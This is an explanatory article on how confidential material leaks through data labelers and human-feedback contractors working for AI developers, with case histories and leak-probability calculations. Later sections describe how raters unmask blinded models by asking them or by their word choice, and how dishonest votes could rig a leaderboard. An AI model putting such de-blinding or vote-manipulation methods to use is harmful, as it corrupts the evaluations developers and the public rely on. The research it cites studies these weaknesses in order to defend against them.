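# Leaks through data annotators and human-feedback contractors at AI developers

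## What data workers do and what they see

Companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, pay large numbers of outside people to label data, write example answers and judge what their models produce. Most of these data workers never deal with the developer. A data vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, recruits them, assigns their tasks and pays them. The workers see confidential material, including answers from unreleased models, written instructions on how a chatbot should behave, signs of what a developer plans to build next and, on some projects, ordinary users' private conversations. Some of this material leaks to reporters, outside chatbots, the open web or intruders.

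### From developer to worker

A developer orders training data from a vendor, and the work then appears as tasks on a work platform, the website or app where people log in and do it. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the German development agency GIZ, describes two types of firm in the middle of this chain: online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen, and outsourcing firms such as Sama, CloudFactory and Teleperformance.

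Often more than one company stands between a data worker and the AI developer. Smith (2025) described contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta had hired them through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. Scale AI owned Outlier, so both Outlier and Scale AI stood between Outlier's workers and Meta. In *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed a job seeker given the pseudonym Katya. She answered a LinkedIn post from a company named Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera. She then signed a contract, agreed to a background check, installed monitoring software and joined a Slack channel with hundreds of others. Her managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

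Data workers normally contract with the vendor, usually as independent contractors. That status is disputed, and Moneywise notes open cases over whether Mercor controls its workers as an employer would. GIZ found that many workers in poorer countries have no written terms at all. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers, describes "complex webs of contractors" between them and the technology companies. To keep its secrets, a developer therefore relies largely on promises that workers it doesn't know have made to another firm.

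Data workers also move between projects and platforms. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026) that seven projects on four platforms hired and then dropped her between February and April 2026. Vendors serve competing developers, so one vendor's files can hold the plans of several rivals. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AI model companies supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is also seeking Chinese developers as customers.

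### How many people do this

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. GIZ writes of "millions", concentrated in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but that figure includes people who moderate social media and label data for self-driving cars as well as those who work on chatbots. Dzieza reports that about 30,000 people work through Mercor each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 workers with college degrees, but that looks like its full roster rather than the number working in a given week. Adding such figures would also count people like Fowler several times.

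The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or around $130 each. The daily total roughly fits the company's revenue, which was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026. Mercor passes about two thirds of that on to contractors, or about $3.7 million a day. Individual pay varies enormously. The union survey found a median of $15 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 or more for the lawyers, bankers and programmers vendors now try to recruit.

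### Labeling data and writing model answers

In labeling, the worker attaches a description to a piece of data, such as the mood of a sentence, the outline of a pedestrian in a photograph, or the words in a recording. Models then learn to reproduce the link between the data and the description. A former tutor named Ernest told Dzieza about listening to minute-long clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marking, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Nobody had told him what the work was for, but many of the clips had someone murmuring "I see" to a chatbot, so he supposed he was helping an AI hold more natural spoken conversations. His guess may be wrong, but it shows how workers can find hints about a product in the raw data even when the vendor explains nothing.

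Writing model answers takes longer. The worker gets or invents a prompt, a request that a user might type, and writes the reply an ideal chatbot would give. The developer trains its model to imitate thousands of these replies, which vendors often call "golden outputs". Some projects also want a "reasoning trace", in which the worker writes out every step towards the answer as if the chatbot had written it. In the most elaborate version, teams of professionals invent a company and create a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts for it, so that other workers can test a model inside it.

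The subjects of these assignments can reveal where a product is heading. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) used internal project documents to show that OpenAI was working on fields as narrow as animal husbandry, aviation and music composition. Some projects also put other companies' secrets at risk. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI have asked contractors to upload files from past or current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which cites Wired. OpenAI supplied a tool for removing private details, but a worker who removes them carelessly could still give the vendor an employer's confidential information.

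### Choosing between two answers

In a comparison task, the worker sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. The project's written instructions, called guidelines, explain what "better" means. Comparisons are the classic form of human feedback, the workers' judgments that developers use to train a model towards the answers people prefer.

People cannot judge every answer a model gives during training, because there are far too many. So the developer uses the workers' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A higher number means that people would probably like the answer more. The usual formula connecting the numbers to the choices, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

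P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a worker will choose A. If the worker does choose A, training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the worker chooses B, the prediction was poor, so training makes a larger correction in the other direction. It might bring the scores to 1.6 and 1.4, which would lower the predicted chance of A to 55%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

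After many thousands of such corrections, the reward model can score answers in place of the workers. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A single recorded choice is almost useless to an outsider. The two answers on the screen and the guidelines are more useful, because the answers may come from an unannounced model and the guidelines describe the behavior the developer wants.

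### Rubrics and stumpers

By Dzieza's account, developers began to worry around the start of 2025 that grading by comparison gave them chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, and a model can improve by trial and error against that check. Few other jobs have a similar check, so developers paid professionals to write tests for their own fields.

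The result is a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answer to one task. A rubric for a question about ending a lease might give three points for the right notice period and two for a warning about the deposit, and subtract one for citing the wrong state's law. The total works as a reward, like the reward model's number, but a reader can see where each point came from. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Vendors can also use the same material to measure finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's AI Productivity Index grades models in law, medicine, consulting and investment banking with tasks and rubrics that its contractors helped create.

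Developers sometimes want rubrics only for things their model still gets wrong, so the worker must first find a "stumper", a request on which the model fails. One retail expert tried to find stumpers involving dashboards for managing inventory. "It sounds easy, but it's really hard," she told Dzieza. A collection of stumpers shows where a model is weak, and the accompanying rubrics describe what the developer wants fixed. A competitor would probably find this more useful than a collection of the model's good answers.

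### Unsafe answers and real conversations

Some workers do red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. They ask for help with a weapon or a fraud, or coax the model into abuse, and record which attempts succeed. They may then write the refusal that the model should have given. This work shows them the developer's rules on what the model should refuse, along with requests that get past the model before anyone has fixed it. It can also be hard on workers. GIZ links repeated exposure to violent and abusive material with anxiety, depression and insomnia, and adds that nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid workers to reveal what they learn on the job, routinely keep them from reporting the harm.

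Other workers read what real people have typed. On her second project at Mercor, Katya rated conversations that seemed to come from users in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. The Meta reviewers in Smith's article saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said such details appeared unredacted more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other clients.

Developers try to remove users' identities from conversations. OpenAI, whose Project Lily pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, hides usernames and filters personal information, but it acknowledged to Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, that sensitive details can still get through. This is partly because reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly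 reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Removing a name also does little to protect someone who has described their job, their town and their divorce. Google also uses human reviewers, as does Anthropic for users who switch the setting on.

| Kind of work | What the worker sees | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Raw text, images, audio or video | Guidelines; product plans, by inference; user data, if the material comes from real accounts |
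| Writing model answers | Prompts by subject, style rules, sometimes files from real jobs | Guidelines; product plans; other companies' documents |
| Choosing between two answers | Paired answers from models in training | Unreleased outputs; guidelines; names or addresses of internal systems |
| Writing rubrics and stumpers | Scoring criteria and a model's failures | Unreleased outputs; guidelines; product plans; names or addresses of internal systems |
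| Probing for unsafe answers | Harmful requests and the model's replies | Unreleased outputs; safety guidelines; names or addresses of internal systems |
| Reviewing real user chats | Whole conversations, sometimes with background on the user | User data; guidelines |

The table includes model names and web addresses because workers who have to stump or probe a model need a page where they can type into it. The address of that page, or an internal model name on it, would have little news value but could help someone reach the model without permission.

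### Four ways out

The simplest way for information to leak is for a worker to tell a friend, a reporter or an online forum. Workers take the NDAs meant to prevent this seriously enough that some invent private nicknames for projects that already have codenames. But the vendors' own hiring works against the NDAs. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how Outlier has recruited journalists to train models, and Katya had also been a freelance journalist.

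A worker can also leak a task unintentionally by pasting it into an outside tool. The retail expert with the inventory dashboards had her time limit cut from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, put her prompt into Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and asked how to make it harder for them. Every vendor forbids this, mainly because developers are paying for human work, but it also gives a confidential test question to the company that runs the chatbot, which may compete with the client.

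Vendors can also expose guidelines themselves by putting them in a shared document that anyone with the link can open. They may forget about the document or never see the danger. Link sharing is tempting because these projects leave no time to check each reader's permission. One Mercor project for Meta had around 5,000 people in its Slack workspace, and Katya's onboarding call for her second contract was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after the contract arrived. An NDA does not prevent this kind of leak, because a stranger can read the document without any worker breaking the agreement.

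Finally, an intruder can break into the vendor and take the material. In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through a supply-chain attack, which enters through software or services a company gets from others, and Meta suspended its work with the vendor. A break-in can expose far more than one worker could, because the vendor holds whole projects for several developers.

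## Anonymous task workers and the first leaks, 2005 to 2022

In November 2005, Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where companies could pay strangers a few cents for small jobs that computers did badly. The name came from an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" that hid a human player. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", and Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world* describes it as designed to hide human labor. The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri later coined the term "ghost work" for jobs like these.

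### How anonymity made the work cheap

A company using Mechanical Turk splits a job into tasks that take seconds or minutes, sets a price for each and posts them. Any worker who meets the company's conditions can take one. The company sees a string of letters and digits instead of the worker's name. It doesn't interview workers and gives them little training beyond the instructions on the page. Almost anybody can do a task such as picking out a shop sign in a photograph, so workers are easy to replace and have very little power to ask for more money. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, opened a similar marketplace in 2007. The Intercept (2019) reported that such sites paid as little as $1 an hour.

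A company that doesn't know its workers can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones in advance. The usual remedy is to buy the same answer several times and go with the majority. If each worker is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two out of three are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If workers answer independently and are each right 80% of the time, the majority answer of three workers is right about 90% of the time, and that of five workers 94%. At a few cents an answer, this costs less than checking workers' references. But three or five strangers now see every item instead of one, which is a serious problem when the item is a photograph of someone's bathroom, though hardly one for shop signs.

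Because workers were anonymous, a client had no practical way to pursue someone in another country for breaking a promise of secrecy, so its main protection was to tell workers next to nothing. Splitting the work into small tasks helped, since someone who sees forty pictures out of a million will rarely work out what the full set is for. Global Labour University (2024) describes how platforms divide the data that AI systems need and distribute the pieces across many workers.

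### Drone images for Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program to build AI that could sort thousands of hours of drone video and help analysts choose targets. Google took a contract on it and needed labeled examples to train its model to distinguish buildings, trees and other objects in overhead images. In October 2017 Google sent CrowdFlower a set of raw images with instructions for labeling them. Google's engineers improved the guidelines over the following month, and the labeling soon began to produce results.

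The labelers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed this to The Intercept. He said customers could identify themselves, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous". A former worker recalled that tasks usually came with a reason, such as drawing boxes around a product so that machines could recognize it, but without the name of the company that would receive the data. Another said the platform named the client only in a handful of cases, typically academic studies.

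Maven became public through sources other than the crowd workers. The Intercept used leaked emails and documents, and Pleskow confirmed his firm's part in an interview at a trade show. Google employees could find out what the contract was for, and several quit while others demanded that the company give up "warfare technology". Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2019) later obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, appeared to hedge on cutting ties completely.

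Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers after the news broke. This is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because someone who had outlined buildings in 2017 had no way of knowing whether the work was for Maven. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

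Keeping the workers ignorant had worked for the client, but it also carried a risk, because a client that hires an anonymous crowd knows little about the people looking at its images. Figure Eight had many users in Russia, Venezuela, Indonesia and the United States. The Intercept did not report which countries' workers handled the Maven images.

Keeping workers ignorant of a project also protects only the information that their tasks don't reveal. A worker who hears strangers read out their addresses learns something private, even if no one has explained the project.

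### The Google Assistant recordings

Voice assistants created many tasks like that. By 2019 Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple had all used people to listen to recordings from their assistants or messaging apps, according to MarTech's *Google sorry about audio review scandal, details privacy changes for Assistant*. Bloomberg reported on Amazon's reviewers in April 2019. After that report, a man who worked for a Google subcontractor talked to the Belgian public broadcaster VRT and showed its reporters the system he used.

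According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, the reporters listened to more than 1,000 recordings, and two more sources confirmed how the work was done. Reviewers corrected a transcript drafted by software, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote out every cough. About a dozen people did this for Dutch. One contractor reviewed around 1,000 clips a week, Fox News reported, so the whole leak equaled roughly a week of one person's work.

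In 153 of the recordings, around 15% of those VRT heard, nobody had said "Okay Google". Some other sound had triggered the device, or someone had pressed a button by accident, and it had recorded bedroom conversations, family rows and business calls. The 15% isn't a reliable estimate of Google's error rate, because nothing indicates that the reporters had a random sample.

Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number before reviewers heard the recordings. VRT still found some of the speakers from addresses they had said aloud, and played the recordings back to them. A couple in Waasmunster recognized their son and grandchild. When reviewers didn't know how to spell a name, they had to look it up on Google or Facebook, and they often discovered who was speaking.

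VRT did not say explicitly why its source came forward, but the complaints it reported suggest that the motive was conscience. One reviewer had to describe a recording of a woman who was definitely in distress. He had specific instructions for passwords and account numbers but no clear ones for a person who might be in danger, which would be an obvious reason to go to someone outside the company.

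Google at first treated the disclosure as misconduct. *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, which it published in July 2019, accused a reviewer of violating its security policies and promised to "take action". It also said that reviewers heard only about 0.2% of audio snippets and were told not to transcribe background conversations. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the recording of the distressed woman, unless she was speaking to her device.

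Google's tone had changed by September, when it apologized in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* for not making its use of recordings easy to understand. It said it had paused human transcription worldwide as soon as it learned of the concerns, but SiliconANGLE's *After scrutiny, Google tightens privacy controls around Assistant voice recordings* (2019) says regulators forced the pause. Existing users would have to confirm that they agreed to human review before it resumed. Google also promised another layer of privacy filters, better detection of accidental recordings and the deletion of most audio after a few months. These steps reduced what a future leaker could reach, but they did not take the work away from contractors.

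A class action that began in the same month as VRT's report took seven years to resolve. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's devices recorded people without consent and that Google sent some of the recordings to unauthorized contractors. In July 2022 the court let buyers of the devices proceed as a class but refused to certify one for users whose recordings a human reviewer had received. Google settled for $68 million before a trial and denies wrongdoing. A judge gave final approval on October 13, 2026, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group, whose claims concern being recorded, can expect about $2 to $10.

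### The Siri recordings

Later in July 2019 an unnamed contractor told the Guardian what Apple's reviewers heard while checking Siri, its voice assistant. Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) summarizes the contractor's claims that reviewers heard medical details, criminal activity and sexual encounters, in clips that often lasted a few seconds. Some clips came with the user's location, contacts or app data. Apple suspended the reviews about a week later, according to Consumer Reports (2019).

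Thomas Le Bonniec, the Siri reviewer who later gave his name, was a different contractor. He read the Guardian's story after leaving the job and decided to support the people in it. His account for the Tech Worker Handbook, *Thomas le Bonniec*, describes how the subcontractor GlobeTech recruited him in 2019 to work in Cork, Ireland. He signed an NDA at his second interview, before anyone had told him what the project was, and understood the job only on his first working day, May 13.

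His target was 1,300 recordings a day, which over an eight-hour shift leaves about 22 seconds to hear each clip and correct Siri's transcript. A reviewer who met that target would hear 65,000 recordings in fifty working days. A former contractor described a similar workload to the Irish Examiner, more than 1,000 recordings a shift, but said most were ordinary commands with only occasional personal data, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*. The two accounts are compatible, since even a small share of 65,000 recordings would be a lot of private conversations.

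GlobeTech and Apple tried to control what the reviewers said more than what they could copy. Trainers told them never to speak to the press, and a manager from Apple watched for too much talking in the office. Le Bonniec assumed that the company monitored everything and that even plugging in a USB stick might set off an alarm. Then he heard a recording of a man describing a sexual fantasy about children. He reported it, and his managers had a colleague check the recording and gave him the number of a helpline. He began taking 10 or 20 screenshots a day and found it "surprisingly easy". He left about a week after hearing the recording, which suggests he took about a hundred screenshots, and he later regretted not taking more.

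He had been hired temporarily to correct transcripts, which let him hear Siri's users, but he also found his way into Apple's internal wiki and read about Siri's planned behavior. He learned which subjects the developers treated as "sensitive topics" and that, after the #MeToo movement, they were rewriting Siri replies they had identified as misogynistic.

Le Bonniec contacted the Guardian and the French news site Mediapart from an alias email address. Mediapart published a story on August 30, 2019 without naming him. He went public the following year in a documentary and then in a letter to European data protection authorities. The privacy group noyb publicized the letter in *Siri* (2020). Friends had warned him that Apple could sue him under the NDA, but he doesn't report being sued.

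Two days before the Mediapart story, Apple had apologized. Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019) reported that reviewers had heard less than 0.2% of requests. Apple would stop keeping audio by default and would use recordings only from people who opted in, though it would still use computer-generated transcripts without an opt-in. Only its own employees would listen to the recordings, which was a bigger change to the work than anything Google announced. Employees can leak too, but Apple hires them directly and controls their computers.

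The American lawsuit over Siri also ended in a settlement. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million fund for owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple had obtained or shared with third parties through accidental activations. Payments came to about $8 a device, with a maximum of about $40, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

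Le Bonniec's disclosures had slower effects in Europe. IAPP reported that Ireland's data protection regulator, which had discussed Siri with Apple in 2019, "followed up again" after his letter. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it was investigating the recordings. SC Media traces that inquiry to Le Bonniec's testimony and a complaint by the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Apple denies misusing Siri data.

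### The Roomba images

The third early leak involved iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and did not begin with a whistleblower. In 2020 the company was collecting pictures from test robots in people's homes to train its software to recognize furniture, shoes and pet waste. It sent images to Scale AI, whose gig workers in Venezuela labeled the objects. Scale AI was recruiting heavily there at the time. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, reports that its subsidiary Remotasks ran a program from March 2020 to April 2021 that offered Venezuelans training and better terms during a deep economic crisis.

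Some of the workers posted images from their tasks in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord. MIT Technology Review later obtained 15 of the images as screenshots and published its investigation in December 2022. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed the face of a boy about eight or nine years old. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) compares the 15 with the about two million images that iRobot had sent to Scale AI. Fifteen is a minimum because it counts only the images that reached the reporters. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) considers it likely that others leaked too.

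Eileen Guo, who led the reporting, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers wanted help identifying odd shapes in homes very different from their own, and weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy. This is a predictable result of crowdwork, which gives people unfamiliar material and no colleagues to ask. The workers had created their own place to ask for help, and neither iRobot nor Scale AI controlled who was in it.

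The pictures probably weren't all posted to get help. The screenshot of the woman on the toilet came with an instruction not to tag it, since it was included only for context. The labelers therefore received an intimate photograph in which they didn't need to identify anything. Whoever posted it may have found it funny or shocking, or may just have been discussing work.

Scale AI said that sharing the images broke its workers' agreement, according to HotHardware, and IBM mentions a written nondisclosure agreement between iRobot and Scale AI. Neither agreement stopped a worker from taking a screenshot. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the reporters got in touch in the fall of 2022, about two years after the project. It also promised measures against another leak but did not answer Guo's questions about what they were. *‘It’s a cage match’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that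 when iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, its co-founder and former chief executive Colin Angle mainly blamed Chinese competition.

Angle had responded to the leak by saying that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent forms, not from customers. Nearly a dozen testers then contacted MIT Technology Review to dispute what they had consented to. They shared copies of their agreements, in which iRobot was allowed to use images for machine learning and promised that outside vendors would be "bound by strict confidentiality". iRobot never mentioned in the forms that other people would look at the pictures. The testers had also signed NDAs, and one of them, who received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recordings, resented that a company so strict with him had passed its "most intimate work to the lowest bidder". iRobot said it had notified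 the people in the 15 images but did not respond when the reporters asked whether it would notify anyone else.

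## How projects are hidden from the people who work on them

Chatbot training made it harder to hide projects from data workers. Workers who compare two answers have to read both, follow the guidelines and often talk to the model, whereas workers who draw boxes around buildings don't need to know what the boxes are for. Demand for chatbot work jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the developers buying it insisted on strict confidentiality. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen data workers and described how vendors kept projects confidential. Vendors gave projects meaningless names, split them into small pieces, and withheld the client's name and sometimes their own. On chatbot projects, they also hid which model had written an answer and gave each project its own chat channel.

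### Small tasks and meaningless names

Task fragmentation means splitting a project into small pieces so that no worker sees the whole. A man Dzieza calls Joe trained hundreds of recruits in Nairobi for the platform Remotasks. The recruits might sort snippets of distorted dialogue by whether a person or a robot had spoken, or upload photos of themselves looking blank, then grinning, then wearing a motorcycle helmet. They had orders not to tell anyone about the work, but they rarely knew what it was for. Victor, another worker who started in Nairobi, once stayed up for 36 hours labeling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds, and he doesn't know what the labels were for.

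The projects had names like Crab Generation, Whale Segment, Woodland Gyro and Pillbox Bratwurst. A codename is supposed to hide the client and the purpose, and Dzieza told Marketplace that you could learn nothing from these. Some later names reveal more. *You Could Be Next*, his 2026 article on Mercor, mentions a team called Management Consulting World No. 133. The name reveals the profession, and the number suggests there could be hundreds of similar teams.

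Vendors now divide chatbot work by stage as well as by item. One worker writes a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, another grades the rubric, and a third uses it to score a model. None of them sees what happens to the data afterwards. But the pieces are much larger than they were on the crowdwork platforms, where a picture of a shop sign revealed almost nothing about the model it would train. A single finished rubric task can expose one of the model's weaknesses.

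### Hiding the client, the vendor and the coworkers

Anonymous clients were normal before chatbots, as on Project Maven, but by 2023 some vendors were hiding their own identities too. Most of the Remotasks workers Dzieza met did not know that Scale AI owned the platform, and neither company's website mentioned the other. Scale AI said it used a separate name because its clients needed confidentiality. Other workers had joined Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech or Gethybrid.io, which all appeared to belong to Surge AI. Surge AI's chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny the connection. Workers on these sites therefore had to find out which vendor ran them before they could make a sensible guess about which developer the work was for.

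"The client" later became the usual name for the developer, including at Mercor. Vendors don't always manage to keep the developer's identity secret, and sometimes the material makes it obvious. For example, Mercor had thousands of people tagging videos from Instagram Reels for Meta, which owns Instagram.

Each project usually has its own chat channel. A woman in Texas, whom Dzieza calls Anna, joined a Slack room of 1,500 people who were training a chatbot codenamed Dolphin. She later found out that it was Google DeepMind's Sparrow. In 2026 Mercor had a Slack channel for Chordus, a project to teach Meta's models to check their answers against several internet sources, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, a project lead wrote there only that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope".

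Separate channels limit what people on one project can learn about another, and they let a vendor cut off someone's access instantly. Ruth Fowler, the screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted, would be typing a rubric when the work page vanished. Then the Slack channel would disappear and she would lose access to the Google documents. She could still have talked about what she remembered after she lost the ability to copy the material.

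### What task fragmentation can protect

A simple calculation shows how far this gets a developer. Suppose it divides 100,000 tasks among 10,000 workers, so that each does ten tasks that nobody else sees. Each worker has a 0.1% chance of leaking, and anyone who leaks gives away all ten tasks. The 0.1% is an assumption for the sake of the example. Suppose also that the workers act independently, so one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely. Then:

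Expected number of leakers = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Expected number of exposed tasks = 10 × 10 = 100, or 0.1% of the project

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

This is an excellent result for the tasks, because the developer keeps 99.9% of its data to itself even though about ten people break their promise. But all 10,000 workers have read the guidelines, so a single leaker can expose them in full. The chance that nobody leaks is about 1 in 22,000.

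To protect the guidelines, a vendor has to show them to fewer people or find people who are much less likely to leak. At the same 0.1% chance of a leak per person, a team of 100 has a 9.5% chance of at least one leak, and the chance reaches 50% at 693 people. For a room the size of Anna's, it would be 78%. With 10,000 readers, each would need a chance of leaking below about 1 in 14,000 to make a leak less likely than not.

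The near certainty of a leak assumes that workers act independently, but real workers share many of the same reasons to talk. Suppose that nobody leaks on nine projects out of ten, while on the tenth something angers the workers and 1% of them leak. The average chance that a worker leaks is still 0.1%, but nine projects in ten keep their guidelines secret, and the tenth loses about 1,000 tasks as well as its guidelines. One such shock came in November 2025, when Mercor ended the Instagram project and invited thousands of its workers to do the same job under the name Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

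### When workers compare notes

Pooling tasks undermines task fragmentation more than a shared grievance does. If 200 of the 10,000 workers join a private group on Discord or Reddit and show each other their tasks, any one of them can leak 2,000 tasks instead of ten. The chance that at least one member does so is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%, so the expected loss from this group is about 363 tasks, compared with two if they had kept their tasks to themselves. If outsiders can read the group, posting a task is enough to expose it.

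Workers have good reasons to form such groups. Victor used unofficial WhatsApp groups to hear about well-paid tasks, and when he had worked out how to do a new one, he started a video call, open to anyone, to show others. Mercor's representatives deleted complaints from the subreddit they moderated, so workers set up two more that the company didn't control, according to *You Could Be Next*. People in these forums are often careful. Someone on a project called Raven might call it Poe, a reference that a casual reader would miss but anyone who knows Poe's poem could work out.

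Most of what they share is advice or complaint rather than whole tasks, so the 363 is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But someone who combines small clues can still identify a project. Victor did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale AI until Dzieza told him. One of Victor's tasks had a codename and did not name the client, but Dzieza saw that its instructions were nearly identical to a set that OpenAI used, and concluded that Victor had probably been working on ChatGPT for about $3 an hour.

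### Why raters don't see the model's name

With model blinding, workers see answers without the name of the model or company that produced them. This helps with secrecy, since a label like "Response A" doesn't reveal that a new model exists. It also makes the ratings fairer. Raters who know where the answers came from may expect a famous developer's answer to be better, or favor the client's answer in the hope of keeping their jobs.

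Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, hides the models' names to keep the voting fair. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two random models and votes for one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions, describes this anonymity as crucial to unbiased feedback and tests how easily a visitor could get around it.

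The easiest way to identify a model is to ask it. "Who are you?" got the name of the model's family or maker more than 90% of the time for every model in the test. For some models, the wording made a big difference. "How should I refer to you as an AI?" always worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models usually gave a family name, such as Llama, but not the exact version. Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model names itself, which protects the ranking but doesn't prevent the visitor from learning who made the model.

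Several of the data workers Dzieza interviewed had discovered the same trick themselves, and learned whom they were working for by asking the chatbot for its company's terms of service. Anna, who evidently knew her chatbot's name by then, asked it, "What is your purpose, Sparrow?" It responded with a link to DeepMind's website and an explanation of how it was trained with human feedback. Anna said she knew "absolutely nothing" about Remotasks, the company paying her.

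A rater who can identify models can also vote dishonestly. In the leaderboard researchers' simulation, an attacker who recognized the target model 95% of the time needed 696 dishonest votes to move an experimental Gemini model from second place to first. Because Chatbot Arena picks models at random, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to get that model often enough. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real-world attempt. A biased worker on a paid project could do more harm per vote, since the vendor may put the client's model in every comparison.

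### Recognizing a model by its style

A developer can train a model not to say its name, but its choice of words may still identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They then adapted a language model to identify which of the five had written a given answer, using 10,000 answers from each to train it and the other 1,000 to test it. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

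The researchers then removed possible clues to see which ones mattered. Accuracy was still 95.1% without punctuation and formatting. It fell to 88.9% when they also shuffled the words of each answer into random order, so most of the signal came from word choice. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" or "based on". A classifier that saw only the first word or part of a word of each answer could still identify which model wrote it about half the time.

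This makes style hard to remove. A vendor could easily strip out bold type and bullet points, but that would barely help. It could have another model paraphrase every answer, but a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on paraphrases still reached 91.4% accuracy. Summaries lowered this to 58.1%. With either paraphrases or summaries, workers would be rating a rewrite instead of the answer the developer wanted them to judge.

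Later researchers used harder tests. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) took one model from each of eight families and collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts. Their best ordinary classifier chose the right model 81.4% of the time. When the answers were fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation, it was still right 55.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed leading chatbots a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without training a classifier or giving the chatbots a list to choose from.

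| Test | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
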